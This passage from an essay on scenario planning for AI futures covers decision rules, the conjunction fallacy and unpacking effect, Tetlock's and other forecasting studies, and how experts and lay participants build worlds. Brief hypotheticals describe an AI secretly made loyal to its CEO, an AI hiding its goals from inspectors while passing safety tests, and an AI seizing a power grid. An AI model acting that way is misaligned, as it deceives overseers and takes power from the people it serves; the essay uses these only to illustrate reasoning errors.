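| Option | One firm leads and stays private | One firm leads and Washington takes it over | No single firm leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: several suppliers | 6 | 6 | 5 |
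| B: exclusive deal | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in that world. Option A has a regret of 3 in the first world and 0 in the others, while Option B has a regret of 0 in the first and 4 in each of the others. A cautious official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose A, because its largest regret is 3 and B's is 4.

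An official who wants the highest expected score needs probabilities. If the first world has probability p and the other two are equally likely, option A's expected score is 6p + 5.5(1 − p) and option B's is 9p + 1.5(1 − p). B's is higher when 3p is greater than 4(1 − p), or when p exceeds 4/7, about 57 per cent. In this example, the threshold is the same however the remaining probability is divided, because B scores 4 points less than A in both of the other worlds.

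Each world is a column in the table, weighted by a probability derived from the forecasts. Under the probabilities worked out earlier, the first world gets only 0.15, so A is clearly better. If forecasters instead gave 0.9 to one firm leading and 0.4 to a takeover, the first world's probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. The link between the two events would determine where in that range it falls, and therefore which option is better.

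Minimising the largest regret requires no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched world as much influence as a likely one. The official would still choose A if the first world were 95 per cent likely. Adding an option can also change how the existing ones rank. Suppose an adviser proposes option C, building the country's entire public sector around the leading firm. Option C scores 12 in the first world and 0 in the others. A's largest regret rises to 6, the same as C's, while B's stays at 4. The rule now favours B over A, although their scores haven't changed.

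## How scenario exercises change people's judgement

Experiments show that reading or writing scenarios can distort people's probability estimates. A detailed story can seem more likely than a plain statement of how it ends, and a possibility can seem more likely after someone divides it into separate cases and describes each one. These distortions can affect an official who weighs several worlds by their probabilities, because the estimates may come from someone who has just spent a day working on scenarios.

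### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year.

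The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the suspension together with the invasion. These estimates can't both be right, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension.

The invasion seems to have raised the estimates because it gave the suspension a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and that the higher answer to the first question raises their estimate for both.

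Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58 per cent wrongly chose "has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "has had a heart attack". When a second, unrelated man was the one over 55, only 29 per cent made the equivalent mistake. Age helps to explain a heart attack only if both belong to the same man. But 29 per cent still made the mistake without that causal link, so supplying a missing cause can't be the whole explanation.

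Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a man under police investigation, and 23 per cent ranked it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the statement about the killing added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to make people judge an act more likely if the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. Scenario writers look for such motives because they make a plot convincing.

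An invented story about control shows how large the error can become. A company gains a clear lead in AI, its chief executive secretly makes the AI loyal to himself, nobody finds out, the government comes to depend on the AI, and by the time officials object they can't reverse anything. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Someone who finds every step likely may well think the coup is likely too.

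The coup is twice as likely to fail as to succeed, but the failures are spread across the steps. It has a 20 per cent chance of failing at the first step, 16 per cent at the second and only 8 per cent at the last. None of these failures makes as good a story as the coup. Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios biases people towards an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

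The Istanbul result has limits. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory estimates, and the estimates were all so low that few people would have had much practice with probabilities that small. People can also follow the rule when somebody points it out. When a group of Stanford students read arguments for betting on one of two sequences of dice rolls, 76 per cent accepted the correct argument, that the longer sequence contained the shorter one. A similar argument helped much less with a question about Linda, a woman whose personality suggested that she was a feminist and not a bank teller. People wrongly thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A warning at the front of a scenario may therefore do little to correct the error.

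Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating that probability.

### The unpacking effect

The conjunction fallacy makes a single story look too likely, and the unpacking effect does the same for a set of stories. When someone splits a broad possibility into described cases, people judge its total probability to be higher.

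In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support for each. A more detailed description of the same event usually brings more evidence to mind, so its support goes up.

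In an example with invented figures, "a company controls advanced AI in 2045" has a support of 4 and "somebody else does" has a support of 6, so the judged probability of company control is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. Company control can be split into three cases, in which the company buys its rivals, captures its regulator or makes the government dependent on it. If each case has a support of 2, the total for company control is 6, and its judged probability rises to 6 ÷ 12, or 50 per cent. Splitting "somebody else" into governments, the public and AI systems instead would have the opposite effect. If that raised its support from 6 to 9, the judged probability of company control would fall to 4 ÷ 13, or 31 per cent. Whoever writes the list of cases can therefore move the answer by 19 percentage points without any new evidence.

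The theory also explains how a person's probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose there are four possible holders of control, each with a support of 3 when described. Someone who considers them one at a time compares each with "anyone else". The other three holders would have a combined support of 9 if they were described separately, but the vague phrase gets only 6. Each holder then has a judged probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 6), or about 33 per cent, and the four add up to about 133 per cent.

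The experiments in *Support Theory* matched its main predictions. When there were only two possibilities, people's probabilities added up to 100 per cent, but when there were more, the total tended to exceed 100 per cent. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. An organiser could therefore ask "In how many of 100 such worlds does a company end up in control?", which should reduce the excess but probably wouldn't remove it.

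### Tetlock's experts imagine the break-up of Canada

Most professional scenario writers would say they are trying to correct overconfidence by making people take more futures seriously. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, tested this approach on political experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock had spent nearly 20 years collecting experts' forecasts and comparing them with what happened. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better, so they should also have been the experts best able to use scenarios.

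Collins describes the exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock first asked experts a simple question, such as whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100 per cent, as they should. He then split the question into many combinations of events, including separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became. When the experts gave each combination a probability, the total averaged 158 per cent, and 209 per cent among the foxes.

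Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports that the experts became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that never happened. The foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that with each contingency "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and it becomes harder to keep all the other possibilities in mind. Specialists presumably know more ways for a country to fall apart, and foxes are more willing to entertain them. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss the scenarios.

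The total of 158 per cent is a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence because it depends on the outcome. An exercise that makes people expect more change will look bad whenever things stay much as they were. Canada did stay together, but Quebec rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. If the vote had gone the other way, the experts who were most swayed by their scenarios might have looked more accurate. Two topics aren't enough to tell whether imagining more change usually makes forecasts worse.

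The form of the exercise may also explain part of the excess. An expert who has to rate 30 combinations and is reluctant to put any below 5 per cent will reach a total of at least 150 per cent, even if none of them seems vivid.

### What rescaling can repair

The usual remedy is to divide every probability by the total. If the total is 158 per cent, a judgement of 40 per cent becomes 40 ÷ 1.58, or about 25 per cent. With the foxes' total of 209 per cent, the same judgement becomes about 19 per cent. This makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent but doesn't change their relative sizes, which the exercise may have distorted.

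In an invented case, an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and 20 per cent that it breaks up. During the exercise, she imagines a dozen kinds of break-up, whose probabilities add up to 78 per cent. She spends no time on ways of staying together, so she leaves that probability at 80 per cent. Her forecasts total 158 per cent, and rescaling them to 100 per cent gives a 51 per cent chance that Canada stays together and 49 per cent that it breaks up. Break-up now looks more than twice as likely as it did before the exercise, only because she thought about it in more detail. If Canada stays together, her penalty under the squared scoring rule rises from 0.04 to about 0.24.

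Something similar seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes. Collins reports that rescaling didn't restore their original answers, and that they ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

A safer order is to estimate the broad outcomes first and then divide each estimate among its cases. The expert would keep her 20 per cent for break-up and divide it among the dozen kinds. If she learned something from the exercise that made break-up seem more likely, she could still raise the 20 per cent, but she would have to say what it was. This doesn't protect her from a bad first estimate, and it would make a useful surprise easier to ignore.

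Tetlock didn't conclude that forecasters should avoid scenarios, and the Good Judgment Project even taught some of its volunteers to use them. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, this training took less than an hour a year and taught people to check that the probabilities they gave their options added up to 100 per cent. That check would have caught the Canada experts' total of 158 per cent, but not any distortion in the relative probabilities.

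### Studies with other results

Anecdotes about scenario planning are much more favourable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001, after one of four scenarios convinced its managers that they needed retail locations, but it also reports that experimental evidence is scarce and conflicting.

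The findings conflict most clearly on confidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) compares two earlier experiments. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students choose strategic issues they cared about and estimate quantities such as profit margins or market share, with a range around each estimate. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios, so they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group who read none.

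Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges because they were answering a second time. Kuhn and Sniezek had one, but their students knew little about the subjects and had nothing at stake. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that either difference could explain the conflict. What people do with the scenarios may matter too. In a note to his MIT Sloan Management Review article *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker mentions that ranges can shrink when people have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they don't believe their own reasons.

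Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied decisions instead, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. This is the most encouraging result of these studies, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just worked through an elaborate method may well think they decided better.

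### Experts in the field

Phadnis and colleagues tested working professionals in three workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies chose the participants for their expertise, and they included shippers, carriers and government planners. They judged real investments, such as highways and rail lines, looking 30 years ahead, and knew that the agency would use their views.

Each expert gave an opinion and a level of confidence a few days before the workshop. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each. In the morning, the experts discussed their own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, they saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. They answered the original questions again after each stage.

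At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements (69.5 per cent) changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence stayed almost the same (0.811 before, 0.814 after). At a state transport department, 55.1 per cent of judgements changed and support for the investments fell from 80 to 73 per cent, again with no significant change in the pattern of confidence. The port's questionnaire used a finer confidence scale, which would pick up more small changes, so the 69.5 and 55.1 per cent figures aren't directly comparable.

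Changes in opinion tended to follow the assigned scenario. When an expert at the port changed a judgement about an investment that was wasteful in the scenario, the judgement became less favourable 69 per cent of the time. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgements much less often, in only 19 of 52 cases. This is a useful warning about AI scenarios, because a single story shifts people's opinions towards its own conclusions and has the least effect on those who are already certain. The evidence is slightly circular, though, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as wasteful in each scenario.

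In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts considered four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of answers that favoured the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for a much more flexible one rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some people would change their answers after a day of talking to colleagues, with or without scenarios. The preference for flexibility may also come partly from the workshop design, since the questionnaire identified the more flexible options and participants spent the afternoon discussing which investments held up in most scenarios. Comparison with a group that had the same discussion without the scenarios would show how much the scenarios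 added.

### A newer trial with a control group

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. One group saw only the figures. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong versions.

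The researchers generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so they knew the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, while those with mild scenarios missed by 24.3 and those with strong ones by 23.4. Standard forecasting software missed by 10.7. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Nearly all the students in every group underestimated how much sales could vary.

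Goodwin and colleagues think the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure and ignored the other. If sales had just gone up, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and the students mistook random variation for a trend. Offering two opposite scenarios therefore didn't balance their judgement. People who have read a fast and a slow AI scenario might make the same mistake after a month of impressive new models.

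The experiment gave scenarios less chance to help than most real situations would. Sales had no trend, so the stories contained no useful information and could only distract. A scenario about a real product might mention a competitor's launch that hasn't yet affected the sales figures. Still, the result fits two older studies that Goodwin and colleagues review. Schnaars and Topol found in 1987 that scenarios made forecasters more confident without making them more accurate, and a 2013 study by Önkal and others also found higher confidence.

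### Confidence, accuracy and choice

Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Compared with | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | The same experts beforehand | Total probability and accuracy | Total rose above 100 per cent; accuracy fell |
| Schoemaker | The same students beforehand | Width of ranges | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | A control group | Confidence in single forecasts | Higher |
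| Meissner and Wulf | Traditional planning tools | Framing bias and self-rated decisions | Less bias; better ratings |
| Phadnis and colleagues | The same experts beforehand | Confidence and choice of investment | Average confidence unchanged; more flexible choices |
| Goodwin and colleagues | A control group | Accuracy and overconfidence | Less accurate; equally overconfident |

A group's average can stay the same even when its members' judgements change a lot. If one expert's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and another's rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the average remains 0.8. Someone can also give a wider range for each quantity, as Schoemaker's students did, and still assign probabilities that add up to 158 per cent. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, which is often true but needs checking against outcomes.

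Accuracy matters most in a forecast, and the evidence on whether scenarios improve it is unfavourable. Tetlock found that scenarios made forecasts worse, as did Goodwin and colleagues, while Schnaars and Topol found no improvement. Nobody can score the forecasts made by Kuhn and Sniezek's students until the 2040s.

Scenarios could still improve decisions even if they worsen forecasts, but the preference for flexible options may not show this, because the unpacking effect could also produce it. For the European official choosing between several AI suppliers and an exclusive deal with one American firm, the exclusive deal has the higher expected score only if the world that suits it is more than 57 per cent likely. The official starts at 65 per cent for that world and 17.5 per cent for each of the other two, and so favours the exclusive deal. After a workshop, the other two worlds seem more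 vivid, and the official raises each to 25 per cent without lowering the first. The total is now 115 per cent, and rescaling to 100 brings the first world down to 56.5 per cent, so the official prefers several suppliers.

If 65 per cent was right, the workshop made the official's decision worse and lowered the expected score by about half a point, but if the official had been overconfident, the workshop helped. The official makes the same choice in both cases, so a move towards flexibility isn't enough to show that anyone's judgement improved.

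These experiments covered subjects such as Canada, Japan, freight and phones rather than AI, but researchers could run a similar one on *AI 2027*. They would randomly assign people to read the race ending, both endings, or a plain summary of the same facts about AI progress. Everyone would divide 100 per cent probability among the possible holders of control before reading, straight afterwards and a month later, and would also forecast some events due within the year. If people who read only the race ending moved sharply towards AI control, and those who read both endings moved no more than those who read the summary, the second ending would have worked as Lifland hoped. Goodwin and colleagues' results with students suggest that readers of both endings might instead pick the one that matched the latest news.

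## When participants reason outside their expertise

Phadnis and colleagues asked freight experts about their own field. But people who imagine a society with advanced AI have to reason about machine learning, government, business and family life, and nobody is an expert in all of them. The Future of Life Institute's contest asked every entrant about both AI safety and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. An expert in one subject would probably have been guessing about the other.

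### An economist and an engineer

An economist and an AI engineer might work together to build a world for 2045 in which advanced AI serves the public. If the economist writes the timeline up to 2035 and the engineer writes the rest, each has to cover the other's subject.

In the economist's part of the scenario, governments heavily fine companies that release unsafe AI, and by 2031 the companies have solved alignment. She treats alignment like pollution, which companies reduce once it costs them enough. But companies usually know how to pollute less. If nobody knows how to check an AI system's goals, a fine won't produce a method by 2031, and a company whose AI hides its goals may believe it has complied.

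The engineer covers the economy just as quickly. In his part, AI does most of the work, everything becomes cheap, and the government shares out the gains. He doesn't say who votes for this or what happens when a company moves its profits abroad.

When the economist and the engineer need a danger for their story, both borrow from films. The economist has an AI wake up one night and seize the power grid, and the engineer has a billionaire bribe a senator. Either could happen in some form, but they choose these plots because they know them, not because anything earlier in the timeline leads there.

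The economist asks how inspectors will know what goals an AI system has. The engineer says confidently that by 2030 they will be able to read them from its weights. He works on making chips run faster and has never studied the inside of a model, but she believes him because he is the only engineer in the room. In a larger group, the facilitator might be the most confident speaker.

Their worst mistake is a contradiction between two passages that each look reasonable alone. The economist promises all 50 million adults in the country a dividend of $20,000 a year, which costs $1 trillion. A 50 per cent tax on AI companies' profits pays for it, which requires profits of $2 trillion. In the engineer's part, hundreds of companies run similar models and compete until prices are barely above cost. If they sell $4 trillion of services at a profit margin of 5 per cent, their profits are $200 billion,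 and the tax raises $100 billion, enough for a dividend of only $2,000.

The full dividend would need a margin of 50 per cent on the same sales, which companies can keep only if their customers have few alternatives. The team must therefore give up the generous dividend, find something else to tax, or accept a few dominant companies. Neither author noticed this choice about who holds control.

### What people saw at real exercises

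Most of the evidence that real participants make such mistakes comes from the impressions of people who were there. None of them counted how often the mistakes occurred.

A finalist in a worldbuilding contest remarked that many entrants didn't realise alignment was difficult, and was surprised by how gloomy many of the stories were about giant corporations and climate change. Novels and news reports have supplied plenty of plots about both, but far fewer about an AI system that passes its safety tests and has the wrong goals. Entrants may have been more pessimistic about corporations and climate change than about alignment because those dangers were more familiar.

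The finalist was also a competitor and gave no figures. Two people could produce figures by reading all 144 entries separately, noting which ones describe a way alignment could fail, and checking how often they agreed.

Better-known experts took part in a project on the economy after AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée started in April 2020. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, report that the World Economic Forum and Russell's centre at Berkeley brought together more than 150 people, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the science-fiction writer Ken Liu. The participants split into two camps over work. One thought people freed from jobs would find better things to do, and usually supported a universal basic income. The other considered such an income an admission of failure, because it would mean accepting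 that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. This second camp hoped people would earn a living from services such as therapy and tutoring.

The project produced six visions, none of which Russell and Susskind consider "unambiguously achievable or desirable". In one, society decides against excessive automation, and in another, people live well because they have little need to work. More expertise wouldn't settle which is better, because the two camps also disagreed about what makes a good life.

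Catenacci (2022), in a summary of *Positive AI Economic Futures*, lists a main challenge for each vision. The challenge for shared prosperity is that a few billionaires could end up owning all the important assets, and for companies that serve the public it is that AI concentrates political as well as economic power. The project therefore considered who might hold control, but only among people. All six visions are based on the assumption that the machines do the work they are given. Russell is a leading researcher on AI safety, so this was surely a deliberate choice of scope. A reader who borrows one of the visions for a complete world could still miss the assumption.

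The World Economic Forum's *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* (2020) explains that the organisers also asked novelists to contribute because of science fiction's "astounding accuracy" in predicting the benefits and problems of technology. But as with Kokotajlo's 2021 post, people remember the stories that came true, which can make science fiction look more accurate than it is.

Fiction shaped the format as well. In Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*, one of the designers describes a session for about 90 people, put together in two weeks. Positive futures can be boring, so each group told its story in four headlines: an obstacle, a hopeful development, a setback and a final success. Every future written this way includes a setback that people overcome, even if no one in the group expects one. The designer calls the workshop a striking success, but the evidence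 is feedback from participants.

The third exercise was a workshop on what kinds of society could last after AGI, held on 14 July 2025 by the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues. The complaint there was that experts speculated too little. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes 13 talks by people from fields including law, political science and machine learning. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to protect their citizens less. Liam Patell answered with a game theory model in which citizens can keep their protections under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. Their exchange gave worldbuilders a specific choice to make about how many states are competing.

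Afterwards, Duvenaud said that speculation by experts is "undersupplied", perhaps because it looks amateurish. He also said he wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses. If he is right about the reason, specialists stay silent to protect their reputations, and people who know less fill in the parts of the imagined world that the specialists know best.

Duvenaud also said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. This is one organiser's judgement, and as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* he already thought such paths were hard to find. Ten of the 13 talks lasted eight minutes or less, which is hardly enough time to set out a path from the present to a stable society. Still, it is discouraging that none of the people he gathered convinced him, since they work on this question professionally.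 The organisers planned a second workshop for December 2025, on culture, economics and governance after AGI.

### Whether specialists forecast better

Researchers have measured how well specialists forecast and found that they have little advantage over non-specialists, so asking specialists instead may not solve these problems.

*Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that experts forecasting in their own field did no better than experts forecasting outside it. The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave each outcome the same probability. Experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates both in and outside their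 own field, so being well informed helped, but further specialisation added more confidence than accuracy.

That is a problem for teams that defer to whoever sounds most certain. The hedgehogs among Tetlock's experts also updated too little when events surprised them, changing their forecasts by only 19 per cent as much as they should have, compared with 59 per cent for foxes. If the evidence called for a change of 30 points, a fox would move about 18 and a hedgehog about 6.

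Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics, and expertise might help more with questions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives some evidence from forecasts the institute collected in 2022. The 169 forecasters included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Educated members of the public did far worse, which fits Tetlock's result for undergraduates.

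Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
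| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four results came from the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four. The experts may also have done better on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general, not because they understood language models. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology too, and there they were less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air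 that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions favoured such rules because they were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Even so, a team that can't find the right specialist can at least extend the current trend before guessing a number.

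The Forecasting Research Institute's later work suggests that the experts are still too cautious about AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) observes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of the panel's longer-range forecasts can't be scored yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, by which time both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

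The same panel includes computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between these groups' beliefs about AI. An organiser who invites one person from each field may therefore not get four different forecasts.

Such a panel's probabilities for whole scenarios are also easy to misread. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out that the figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress were the chances that each scenario would match reality best, not the chances that it would come true. The institute agreed to correct this. The reader also suspected that the question had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. If so, someone certain that 60 per cent would choose "moderate" would answer 60, despite having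 no doubt that it would be the most common choice.

So far, short-term forecasting scores don't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

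### Spotting what can't happen

Worldbuilding teams may still need specialists, because checking whether a mechanism could work takes different skills from forecasting a result. A chemist may be no better than a journalist at predicting the price of hydrogen in 2030, but will immediately spot the error if a scenario includes a plant that makes hydrogen containing more energy than the plant uses to produce it.

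A specialist's ability to recognize an impossible step matters more to a scenario than a slightly better forecast would. Suppose a world depends on six steps, and the team gives each a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, so the probability of all six is about 0.53. If a specialist lowers one step to 0.8, the total falls to 0.47, which will hardly change anyone's plans. But if the specialist shows that the step is impossible, the total falls to zero and the team has to find another route.

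Specialists may call something impossible when they only think it unlikely. An expert reviewer in 2022 could have told a scenario writer to cut the Olympiad result, because experts on average gave it less than a 10% chance. A reviewer who wants to remove a step should therefore have to say what prevents it, such as a law of physics, a sum that doesn't add up or a court whose approval is needed. "AI won't be able to do that by 2030" is a forecast, and a specialist's forecast shouldn't be enough to remove a step.

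Neither Tetlock nor the institute tested whether specialists are better at finding impossible steps. A researcher could plant ten impossible steps in a set of scenarios and give the scenarios to specialists in the relevant field, specialists in other fields and members of the public. The researcher would then count how many of the ten each group found and how many sound steps it rejected. I expect specialists to find more of the impossible steps, but they might also reject more sound ones.

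### What people outside the field contribute

A world written entirely by specialists would have gaps too. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union to write short stories about harm that generative AI might do to the news within five years. They collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers. After removing 20 that were off topic and 17 that a language model might have written, they had 119 stories from people in 18 countries.

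The harms fell into 50 kinds. Only nine, including job losses, fake news and polarisation, came up in all three groups, while 20 came up in just one. News consumers accounted for 11 of those 20, although they were the smallest group. They wrote more than the others about mental health and whether people could still trust the news. Content creators wrote in detail about falling quality. Only news consumers mentioned one actor gaining a monopoly over opinion, and only developers wrote about losing control of AI, so a study that left out either group would have missed one of these harms.

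These counts probably exaggerate the differences between the groups. A harm that only one person thought of counts as unique to that person's group, even if all three groups think alike. Kieslich and colleagues also told consumers to write about a consumer, creators about a creator and developers about a developer, which would itself produce some differences. They gave this instruction because participants in a trial run had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, which is weak evidence that people write poorly about lives they don't know.

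Practical experience seems to have influenced how participants judged a proposed EU rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. Among content creators, 29 per cent thought the rule would do nothing to prevent the harm in their story, compared with 18 per cent of developers and 15 per cent of consumers. Some of the doubters expected readers to ignore the labels, and others expected people with bad intentions not to use them. The groups are too small for the difference to prove much, but the objections would be useful to a lawyer drafting the rule.

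No group mentioned AI's environmental impact, which experts often raise. The instructions directed people towards the news, so the omission may be due more to the task than to the participants. Some of their remedies had problems that a lawyer would have spotted. For example, a total ban on generative AI could conflict with freedom of expression. Most participants were white and well educated, so the study widened the range of occupations more than that of backgrounds.

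### Four remedies

Organisers can brief participants before they write. Kieslich and colleagues gave everyone an introduction to what generative AI can do and where it fails, including its problems with accuracy and bias. Inaccurate and biased news then turned up in all three groups' stories. Because everyone received the briefing, the study can't show whether participants understood it and built on it or just repeated it. Giving the briefing to a random half of the participants would have tested this.

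The evidence for mixed teams is better, but it only covers forecasting. The Good Judgment Project found that working in teams improved accuracy, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Neither result shows that a team drawn from several fields builds a more coherent world. A median works best when people make their estimates separately. Suppose five people privately expect a technology in 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30 years, for a median of 8. If the one who says 3 speaks first and sounds sure, the others might answer 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the median drops to 5 even though no one has learned anything. Teams can avoid this by writing down their estimates before they talk.

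Specialists can also review a draft, as 20 experts did for the Centre for Future Generations. Kieslich and colleagues suggest expert workshops as a next step for their stories but didn't hold any. None of these projects compared reviewed worlds with unreviewed ones. Reviewers who check only their own field can also miss contradictions between fields. An economist might approve the $20,000 dividend and an engineer might approve the hundreds of competing models, without either noticing that the two conflict. To find such conflicts, someone has to follow each important number, such as the companies' profit margin, through every part of the world that depends on it. Techdirt reports that at the World Economic Forum workshop, each group listed what its society should try to maximise, and another group explained how that could go wrong. This is an easy way to get a second look, though the organisers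 didn't measure which problems were found.

The remaining remedy is to label each claim with how much its author knows about the subject. The imagined team's list might look like this.

| Claim | Author | Basis | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines lead companies to solve alignment by 2031 | Economist | Knows about fines, guessing about alignment | An alignment researcher |
| Inspectors can read an AI system's goals from its weights by 2030 | Engineer | Guessing, since he works on chips | Someone who studies the inside of models |
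| Competition pushes AI prices down almost to cost | Engineer | Guessing | The economist |
| A tax on AI profits pays everyone $20,000 | Economist | Her own field, but depends on the claim about prices | Both |

With the list, the economist would have received the claim about prices and would probably have seen how it affected her dividend. The list would also help readers. In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's contest, kokotajlod argued that it matters much more to warn the people who hope to learn from the worlds than to warn the contestants.

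However, authors can't mark a gap they don't know about. An entrant who thought alignment was easy would have marked it as settled, so someone else on the team should assign the marks. None of these projects has tested these marks, but the experiment with planted errors could do so by giving half the reviewers a marked copy and half an unmarked one, then comparing how many errors each group finds.
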